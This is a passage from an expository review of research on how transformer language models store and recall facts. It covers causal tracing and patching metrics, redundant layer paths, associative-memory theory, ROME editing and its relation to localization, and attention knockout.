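The choice of metric changes which token looks important. Meng and colleagues measured probability. Zhang and Nanda compared this with a logit difference, the logit of the right answer ("Paris") minus that of the swapped subject's answer ("Rome"). They added up the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the middle tokens of the subject:

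| How they removed the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Measured by logit difference, the last subject token's effect is only slightly larger than that of other tokens after a swap, and it is smaller than that of the middle tokens after noise. The early site still appears on this measure, but it is less concentrated on one token than the original heat maps suggest.

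Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero. This matters for any study of conflict, where some components may work by lowering an answer. If corruption has already reduced the right answer's probability to 3%, restoring a component that works against that answer can lower it by at most three percentage points, and the effect will be lost in random variation. In the John and Mary task, the probability metric detected only one of two heads known to lower the right answer, while the logit difference detected both.

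Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of MLP layers together gave a higher peak than restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects, by factors of 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 for windows of three, five and ten layers. If the layers contributed independently, the two results should be equal. Layers may need one another's output, or a window may keep corrupted information from entering between them. Single layers showed only a weak peak, around layer 15. The MLP effect "at layer 17" in the earlier table is therefore a joint effect of roughly layers 13 to 22 and can't be divided among them.

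Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens, measuring logit differences and patching single layers first. Swapping tokens also lets the researcher choose what to trace. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country locates the components that select the attribute, while swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates those that process the landmark. But this method doesn't reveal components that treat both prompts alike. For example, patching between Angela Merkel and Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country will not reveal the part of the model that detects that a country should come next.

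### Attention or MLPs at the subject

The early site might also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact sentences with correctly predicted answers. As in the original method, they added noise and measured effects on probability. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, early MLP outputs had the large effects at the last subject token, but in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, early attention outputs did.

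To measure how far the effects gather in a few layers, Choe and colleagues computed a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |E_i - E_j|}{2L \sum_i E_i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the normalised average indirect effect of layer $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers. If every layer has the same effect, $G$ is 0. If one layer has the entire effect, $G$ is $1 - 1/L$, or about 0.96 for a model with 28 layers. Attention effects in the two Qwen-based models were highly concentrated, and Choe and colleagues report that they peaked at layer 4. The effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama were spread more evenly. $G$ measures how unevenly the effects are spread, not how large they are, so a block type with tiny effects could still score high.

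They then severed the layers where each type of block was most concentrated and recorded how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek model derived from Qwen | 84% | about 0% |

By this measure, attention matters less in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, and MLPs matter a great deal in all four models, which contradicts the restoration result. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to attention's ability to route information around a blocked layer, so they ran a third test. They set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers and examined the model's 50 most likely output tokens. Their score, the objects rate, is the share of those tokens that are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia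 paragraphs about the subject. The rate fell substantially when they zeroed early attention in the Qwen-based models and when they zeroed early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. They conclude that Qwen-based models store a substantial part of their factual associations in early attention.

That seems too strong. The objects rate counts many words connected with the subject, not just the correct answer. Attention at the last subject token also has a more basic function, collecting the earlier tokens of the name. A model that can't connect "Needle" with "Space" is unlikely to produce "Seattle", wherever it stores the fact. Choe and colleagues did test 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and the difference between the families remained. But a head can also attend to its own position, so restoring the attention output may just bring back a clean version of the name, which the noise had corrupted.

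Their results for the other 13 models are also mixed. GPT-2 Large also has sizeable early attention effects. In Llama 3.2 3B, blocking early attention caused a clear drop. For the Qwen family as a whole, the restoration tests point to both kinds of block. The researchers compared MLP width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size across models, but none of these explains which models rely on attention.

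Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and found that MLPs account for most of the effect at the early site in both, with a secondary contribution from early attention in Qwen. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect for the same fact to compare models with different baseline probabilities. When they sorted facts into three groups by the model's confidence, restoring activations at the early site recovered 65% to 86% of the lost probability in Llama and 69% to 77% in Qwen. They found the same site, with weaker effects, in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), which uses an approximate form of patching, reports that both MLPs and attention are active in early layers at the subject in every language model it tested. Qwen models probably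 use early attention, in addition to MLPs, more than GPT-2 XL does.

### Several paths to the same fact

Restoring one place at a time can't show whether the model needs that place to recall the fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched instead for small sets of layers that are enough to process the subject. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts with single-token answers that the model gets right. As in Meng and colleagues' work, no prompt contains a competing claim.

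For example, one prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". A second prompt replaces Angela Merkel with Bill Gates, and its answer is "English".

1. Find out where work on the subject can stop. The researchers copy the subject's vectors from one layer into all higher layers, so that nothing further happens to them, and look for the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German".
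2. Send the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly into a layer as high as possible below that limit. The layers it jumps over receive the vectors for Bill Gates, so any head that reads the subject there picks up the wrong person. In the illustration, a jump into layer 5 gives "English" and fails, but a jump into layer 4 works.
3. Pass the output of layer 4 to the highest later layer that still gives "German", here layer 8, and repeat until the subject needs no more processing.

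Each jump is the longest that works, so removing a layer from the path would require a jump that has already failed. Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without the limit from the first step, so it could end in any layer and might produce a different path.

| Averages over 2,000 prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| First path: last layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
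| First path: length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Second path: last layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Second path: length, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The title's term "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, where two-thirds of the first paths skip no layers. The second paths skip many more layers, 6.5 on average in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen. Parts of the two paths are sometimes interchangeable. When Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a first path to the end of the second path for the same prompt, at least one combination worked for 35.4% of the Llama prompts and 32.8% of the Qwen prompts.

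Later positions sometimes need more than the final vector of a path. In one test, the researchers gave the final vector of the first path to all higher layers and the Bill Gates vectors to all lower ones. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. In those cases, later tokens must also have drawn on the subject at some earlier layer. About 15% of all paths needed correct information to leave the subject's position in layer 0. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this, since a specific attribute should hardly exist so early. Perhaps the information that leaves at that stage is about the name.

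These results may also partly explain why the logit lens shows so little in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues could read almost no trace of either answer in the first 15 layers, although they used very different prompts. Hochman and colleagues find that processing at the subject can usually stop around layer 5. They take this to mean that the attribute is fully available by then, but the copying test shows only that no further processing is necessary *at the subject*. The positions after the subject still pass through all 32 layers, and they could complete the recall from a vector that contains little more than the subject's identity. This is clearest for a prompt like "iPhone was developed by", where the subject comes before the relation, so its vector can't yet reflect the question.

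That identity is also hard to read. Hochman and colleagues inserted vectors from the paths into another prompt that asks the model to describe the inserted content, and checked whether the output included the full name. For vectors from the first paths, it did for 12.9% of subjects in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. So a vector may be enough to produce the right answer even though neither reading method recovers much from it.

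The layer numbers depend partly on the procedure. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with copies of Merkel's own vectors instead of Gates's, the paths had nearly the same length (5.88 layers, compared with 5.91, for first paths in Llama), but the second paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, almost four layers deeper. The search also follows only one branch, so there are probably more paths than it found. The researchers don't know whether the model uses the second paths in an ordinary run. The ability to use them could be a remnant of training that only shows up under intervention.

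### What an effect at one layer implies

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, as causal tracing does, tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the model needs the clean one. The two tests can disagree. Take two layers that contribute to an answer:

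| | Restore one layer in a corrupted run | Corrupt one layer in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | Answer returns | No change |
| Both layers are necessary | No change | Answer lost |

Real models are less clear-cut, but the results above show signs of both rows. In GPT-2 XL, restoring single MLP outputs recovered almost nothing while restoring ten together recovered a lot, as expected if the layers depend on each other. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention had a large effect and severing it had a small one, which is consistent with redundancy. The second paths show redundancy more clearly, because whole sets of layers can substitute for one another.

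When components are redundant, finding no effect from replacing one is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that when several causes are each sufficient, removing them one at a time makes each look irrelevant. Some components also contribute more after another is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

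If one thing affects a second and the second affects a third, the first doesn't always affect the third. In an example that Mueller borrows, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Similarly, an MLP block can change the vector at "iPhone", and that vector can affect the answer, without the block affecting the answer. Researchers therefore have to test the whole route from the block to the answer.

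A large effect is better evidence, but it doesn't establish where a fact is stored. The vector that Meng and colleagues restored in layer 15 contains everything the lower layers had written to that position, so its effect can't be attributed to layer 15's weights alone. Their severing test narrows the source to the MLP blocks as a group, but it doesn't show whether those blocks look up "Seattle" or turn the subject's name into a form that later layers can use.

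Hochman and colleagues infer from their interchangeable paths that models store facts redundantly across the weights of many layers. They may well be right, but a single copy of a fact could also produce such paths if later positions use it and it responds to more than one version of the subject's vector. Patching doesn't change the weights, so it can't distinguish between these two arrangements.

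## How weights can hold facts, and what editing them shows

A weight matrix could hold the link between the iPhone and Apple by acting as an associative memory, a simple idea from linear algebra that dates from the early 1970s. Researchers have also used this idea to write false facts into a trained model and to test claims about where facts are stored.

### A matrix that holds two facts

An associative memory represents the thing asked about by one vector, the key $k$, and the answer by another, the value $v$. To store a pair, one adds its outer product $vk^\top$ to the matrix. This is a grid of numbers whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $v_a$ times $k_b$. A matrix with several facts is the sum

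$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

To look up a fact, one multiplies the matrix by its key:

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

If every key has length one and is at right angles to the others, the first term is exactly $v_j$ and the second is zero. If the keys are not at right angles, the second term mixes in the values stored for other keys.

An example with invented numbers shows both cases. Let the key for "iPhone" be (1, 0) and the key for "Walkman" (0, 1), and let the values be (1, 2) for "Apple" and (2, −1) for "Sony". The memory is

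$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by the iPhone key gives the first column of $W$, (1, 2), which is the value for "Apple". Scoring each value by its dot product with this result gives 5 for "Apple" and 0 for "Sony".

A trained model would probably give two consumer gadgets similar keys. Suppose the Walkman's key is (0.6, 0.8), which still has length one but has a dot product of 0.6 with the iPhone's key. The lookup for "iPhone" now returns "Apple" plus 0.6 times "Sony", or (2.2, 1.4). "Apple" still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. If the PlayStation, also made by Sony, is then added with the key (0.6, −0.8), the lookup returns "Apple" plus 1.2 times "Sony", and the memory gives the wrong answer.

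| Facts in the matrix | Score of "Apple" for the iPhone | Score of "Sony" for the iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone and Walkman, keys at right angles | 5 | 0 |
| iPhone and Walkman, overlapping keys | 5 | 3 |
| iPhone, Walkman and PlayStation, overlapping keys | 5 | 6 |

In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ keys can be at right angles to one another, so a matrix that holds more than $d$ facts will have some interference between them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that if keys and values are random vectors of length one, a $d \times d$ matrix can still hold $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors. The overlaps between random vectors are small and vary in sign, so they largely cancel. The proof assumes that no two keys share an answer. As the PlayStation example shows, interference from facts with the same answer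 adds up, and the capacity may then be as low as $d$.

### Keys and values in an MLP block

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to MLP blocks, treating each hidden unit as a memory with its own key and value. They examined a 16-layer language model with 4,096 hidden units per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen units, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

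The values were less clear. Geva and colleagues projected each one onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, and checked whether its top token matched the word that came next in the passage that activated the unit most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and they matched for at most about 3.5% of units in the upper layers. That is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most units still don't work like dictionary entries. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from every individual unit's top token. A block that retrieves "Apple" at "iPhone" therefore probably uses many units at once.

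Meng and colleagues therefore treat the activity of all hidden units together as one key instead, and only the block's second matrix as the memory. Each fact is then spread across the whole matrix, as in the example above, and has no unit of its own.

### Writing a false fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this view. ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a false answer about one subject. For example, an edit can make the model answer that Google developed the iPhone. This edit uses a key $k_*$ for the iPhone and a value $v_*$ that leads to the answer "Google".

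The method computes the key by running the model on the subject's name after 50 random snippets of text and averaging the activity of the hidden units at the last subject token. It finds the value by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Google" when substituted for the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "iPhone is a", so that the model still describes the iPhone as a phone.

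The matrix must now return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise change as little as possible. The existing keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values are the columns of $V$. The new matrix $\hat W$ follows in four steps.

1. Assume that the original $W$ fits the existing pairs as well as possible, in the sense that it minimises the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $WKK^\top = VK^\top$.
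2. Minimise the same error for $\hat W$, but under the condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The condition brings in an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier), and the equation becomes $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$.
3. Subtract the first equation from the second and write $C$ for $KK^\top$. This leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so, if $C$ has an inverse,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

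4. Multiply both sides by $k_*$ and use the condition to find the unknown vector:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the output the edit should produce and the matrix's current output. The edit is called "rank-one" because it is a single outer product. It resembles storing one more fact, except that $C^{-1}$ turns the key away from directions that are common among other keys.

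The iPhone and the Walkman with overlapping keys can show what this correction does. The matrix that fits both facts exactly has the rows (1, 1.75) and (2, −2.75), and $C^{-1}k_*$ is (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the Walkman's key. If "Google" has the value (−2, 1), then $\Lambda$ is (−2, 1) − (1, 2) = (−3, −1), and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1.75\\2&-2.75\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-3\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-2&4\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

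The iPhone's key now returns (−2, 1), "Google", while the Walkman's still returns (2, −1), "Sony". If the edit had used the plain key instead of the corrected one, Sony's score for the Walkman would have fallen from 5 to 2. A real layer handles many more keys than it has dimensions, so the correction can only limit how much the edit changes the outputs for other keys. There is also no full list of a real layer's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

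"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. The same test on reworded prompts shows whether the edit generalises. For neighbouring subjects, which share the original true answer, that answer should remain more probable than the false one.

| Method | False answer ahead | False answer ahead, reworded prompt | True answer ahead, neighbouring subjects |
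|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with limits on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Plain fine-tuning spread the false answer to other subjects, and limited fine-tuning often failed to carry it over to new wordings. ROME largely avoided both problems. On GPT-J, it scored 99.9% on the original prompts, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbouring subjects, compared with 83.0% on neighbouring subjects before editing. In GPT-2 XL, its edits were weaker on paraphrases, where the false answer was on average 62.7 percentage points more probable than the true one, compared with 97.9 points on the original prompts.

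One edit made GPT-2 XL associate Pierre Curie with medicine. In the text it then generated, Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. The model still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Such edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's description of the Space Needle would not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

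Meng and colleagues also tried edits at other layers and tokens. The edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Because causal tracing had pointed to the same region, they took this as confirmation that the middle MLP blocks store the facts.

### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

That argument compares averages. If tracing shows where a model holds a fact, editing each fact should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effects for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. GPT-J has 28 layers, and ROME normally edits the sixth. For many of the facts, tracing found the largest effects in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

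They edited every fact separately at nine layers from the first to the last. For each layer they also traced the fact, restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time, and noted the largest effect at any token as a share of the lost probability. They measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieves:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

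At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

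One weakness of these figures is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% must come from the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion using scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried three other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and four other goals for the edit. For a university in Madrid, they erased the answer "Spain", strengthened it, replaced it with the model's output when noise hides the subject, or trained the model to output "Spain" despite the noise. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most with the last of these goals, which resembles tracing.

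The result on erasure is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored in one place, because erasing such a fact should depend on finding where it is stored.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit overrides the stored fact. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so one edited layer could outweigh five or ten others, earlier or later. They write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," but admit that this is puzzling, since a model's layers are not interchangeable and later ones depend on getting the right input.

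They also argue that tracing and editing show different things. Tracing shows which activations carry information about the fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the output. The tracing results could then be correct without helping anyone choose which weights to edit. By the same reasoning, a successful edit does not confirm what tracing found.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of patching along single directions in a model's activations, offers a mechanism for such mismatches. It constructs a network with three hidden units that returns its input. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always zero, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect. For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). A researcher then patches in the activation from an input of 5, but only along the direction in which units 1 and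 2 increase equally. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for an input of 5. The patch changes the output by making unit 2 nonzero, while unit 3, which carries the input in normal operation, stays at 1.

Similarly, in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, patching one direction in an MLP block reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% on average, while replacing the whole block's activity slightly increased it. A ROME edit also adds an output along one chosen direction, so it could work through the same kind of dormant route even if the edited layer did not hold the fact.

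*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes the strongest case against inferring location from successful edits, although it concerns truthfulness in general rather than single facts. Wang and Veitch picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. A standard edit to these heads made the model more truthful than the same edit to random heads. But when they searched for the best possible edit to each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the results of retraining the heads of the whole model. Of 24 heads drawn at random and edited one at a time, five worked this well, although none of the five had outputs that distinguished true from false answers well.

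ROME also searches for the best possible value. Its success therefore shows that a middle MLP block *can* hold a false fact in a form that the rest of the model uses, even when the prompt is reworded. Its success is much weaker evidence that the block held the true fact before the edit.

### Theories of where training puts facts

Mathematical models of small transformers also allow facts to be stored in more than one place. Nichani and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. They assumed that the embeddings are random and fixed, and that no two relations share an answer. They proved that suitable weights exist for answering every query correctly if the MLP has roughly as many parameters as there are facts, or without an MLP if the attention matrices are large enough. They also followed the training of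 a simplified attention model and found an early stage in which the model has learned the relation but ignores the subject, so it gives a plausible answer of the right type.

*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses training with both attention and an MLP, and reports that trained models can reach this kind of capacity. In part of the range tested, the number of facts a model learned grew in proportion to the size of its MLP.

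In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary text instead of artificial facts. They proved that in transformers without MLPs, starting from very small weights, the first steps of training produce weights that are simple combinations of word statistics, such as which word follows which and which words occur in the same contexts. In Pythia-1.4B, which does have MLPs, the weights matched this prediction well early in training, but the match then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. So attention weights can learn that "fish" goes with "pond", but the theorem doesn't address whether they also learn facts such as that Apple developed the iPhone.

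Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, place the facts in the embeddings rather than the MLP. In their theory, each of $R$ relations pairs each of $N$ subjects with a different answer, and all relations share the same set of answers. The result depends on letting the model learn its embeddings, which Nichani and colleagues had held fixed. The vector for "iPhone" can then contain a block for each relation, one with the developer, one with the year and so on. The MLP only selects the block for the queried relation. It holds no facts, and the same MLP would work for any set of products.

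The first theorem states that a one-layer transformer can answer every question this way with an embedding dimension of $6R\log N + 1$ and an MLP whose width also grows only with $R \log N$. This doesn't compress the facts. The total number of parameters is about the same as in the older constructions, but most of them are in the embedding table. Three further theorems cover chains of $k$ relations, such as "the mother of the wife of". One shows that a model which answers such questions without error in a single pass must pay for it, either in weights or in embedding size. The others give constructions:

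| Question | Layers | Embedding dimension grows with | MLP width grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relation | 1 | $R\log N$ | $R\log N$ |
| $k$ relations in one pass, facts in the MLPs | $k$ | $k + \log N + \log R$ | $NR$ |
| $k$ relations in one pass, facts in the embeddings | $k$ | $R^k\log N + k$ | $R^k\log N$ |
| $k$ relations, writing out each intermediate answer | 1 | $R\log N + k$ | $R\log N$ |

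These theorems don't show that training finds such a solution, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for 16 relations, while frozen random embeddings needed at least 512. In the best test of the theory, they froze a trained MLP, invented a new set of facts and computed subject embeddings that encode them. The MLP reached substantial accuracy on the new facts without retraining, which a lookup table of the old facts could not do. When models were too small, 78% to 84% of their errors were answers that were true of the subject but for a different relation, as the theory predicts.

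The evidence from pretrained models is thinner. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear map for each relation, from the vector at the last subject token to the output vector of the correct answer, and tested it on new subjects. On a benchmark of Wikipedia facts, the map ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time in two Llama models and a Qwen model. Always giving the most common answer would score 14% to 18%. The maps worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network. One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, on which the logit lens works so poorly, so the vector at "iPhone" may contain "Apple" in a form that has to be mapped to the output space before it can be read. But as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, a successful map shows only that the answer can be recovered from the vector, not that the model recovers it this way.

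The input embeddings also did worse than later layers. For facts about people, the average score (where 1 means the right token always comes first) rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. So in a deep model, something has to build the structure that the theory places in the embeddings, and early MLP blocks could do this. If they do, the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because MLPs would add facts to the subject's vector in some layers and select among them in others. A ROME edit would fit either account, since it makes the subject's vector favour "Google" whatever the block normally does.

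### Learning to use a memory that is already there

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) assume the facts are already stored and study how attention learns to use them. In their example prompt, "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the model must infer from the first two pairs that the relation is nationality and then recall Curie's.

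The hand-built model has one attention head and one MLP block. All embeddings are at right angles, and each relation again pairs every subject with a different answer. For each subject and answer, one hidden unit has a key that is the sum of the subject's vector and the vectors of all relations that connect the two. Its value is the answer. (Two more units let the block recover a missing relation or subject in the same way.) Given "iPhone" plus "developed by", the unit for iPhone and Apple matches both and has an activation of 2. "Google" gets 1 from a unit that matches only "iPhone" and 1 from a unit that matches only "developed by", so the two companies would tie if the block were linear. The block squares each activation before adding them up, so "Apple" wins by 4 to 2.

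The training analysis freezes this memory and adjusts only how much attention each position receives. It also makes the task much easier by training the model to output the correct relation before the answer, and by restricting its choice at each step to tokens of the right type. Without the relation as a training target, the model's accuracy could not exceed one third.

The difficulty lies in identifying the relation. If attention is equal on Einstein, Germany, Newton and England, the model sees the four names as an unordered pile. It can't rule out a relation that connects Einstein with England and Newton with Germany. Huang and colleagues show that, in the smallest case, the correct relation's lead over this swapped one is proportional to

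$$(v_1 - v_3)(v_2 - v_4)$$

where $v_1$ to $v_4$ are the attention weights on the four names in order. Equal weights give a lead of zero. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give a positive lead, because the model now attends to Einstein and Germany as a pair.

One theorem shows that, for three subjects and all six possible relations, training converges to such a pairwise pattern if the output softmax is sharp enough. Another guarantees at least 99% accuracy on the final answer for $n$ subjects, after training on a number of examples that grows only with a power of $\log n$. This second theorem assumes that no two pairs fit more than one relation and that misleading alternatives, including swapped ones, are common. In experiments, eight training sequences were often enough to identify the relation.

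Huang and colleagues also found pairwise attention in a model with eight subjects when they trained the MLP on the facts first instead of constructing it. So a model can learn a new way of using its facts while the weights that hold them stay the same. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this extends to full pretrained transformers. The pairs in their prompts always match the stored facts, so the theorems do not cover a prompt that pairs the iPhone with Google, where the model would have to choose between recalling an answer and copying one.

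## Blocking attention to trace the route from subject to last token

When a model completes "The iPhone was developed by" with "Apple", attention has to carry information from "iPhone" to the final "by", either directly or through the words in between. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this route by blocking attention between positions and measuring how much the prediction suffered. This method, called attention knockout, tests when information has to move between positions, whereas causal tracing tests which vectors can restore an answer.

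### The mask behind a knockout

An attention head scores every position and converts the scores into weights with a softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the head computes from the stream at the two positions, $d_h$ is the number of entries in each, and $M$ is a table called the mask. In GPT models, the mask is minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$ and zero everywhere else. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, and $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, so no position can attend to a later one.

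A knockout adds more $-\infty$ entries to the same table. To cut the link from the subject to the last position $N$, it sets $M_{Nj} = -\infty$ for every subject position $j$, in every head of the chosen layers. "Was" and "developed" can still attend to "iPhone".

A single blocked layer leaves its neighbours free to carry the same information. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked a window of consecutive layers, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model, none with a false statement and all of them prompts that the model completes correctly. For each window they computed the relative change in the probability of the answer $a$:

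$$\frac{P_{\text{blocked}}(a) - P(a)}{P(a)}$$

A fall from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, is a change of −60%.

Blocking attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other positions, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Most of the subject's contribution came from its last token. If the last position could still attend to that token, the model usually gave the answer even with the rest of the name blocked. When it couldn't, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

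### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Based on these two peaks and further tests, Geva and colleagues propose that recall happens in three steps. First, early MLP blocks add many attributes to the vector at the last subject token. Then information about the relation reaches the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the requested attribute from the subject.

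To measure enrichment, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention a subject and removed common words, which left about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. They then projected the vector at the last subject token onto the vocabulary and measured what share of its top 50 tokens were candidates. (Choe and colleagues' objects rate is a similar measure.) For "iPod Classic", the top tokens in layer 25 include general product words such as "Edition" and "Mini". By layer 35 they include "Bluetooth", "iPhone" and "Apple". The share rises to an average of nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's input embeddings.

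Next they set the MLP outputs at this position to zero in ten consecutive layers and measured the rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP outputs lowered it by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that early MLPs in GPT-2 XL add subject-related information to the subject's vector, but weaker evidence about any single fact. The rate counts every word that tends to appear near the subject, and it is affected by the logit lens's problems with early layers. In the Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues tested, early attention also contributes to this step.

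The test for extraction is stricter. Geva and colleagues projected each attention block's output at the last position and checked whether its top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. For MLP blocks, the figure was 31.3%. Knockouts then showed which positions the attention blocks depend on:

| Positions hidden from the last position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
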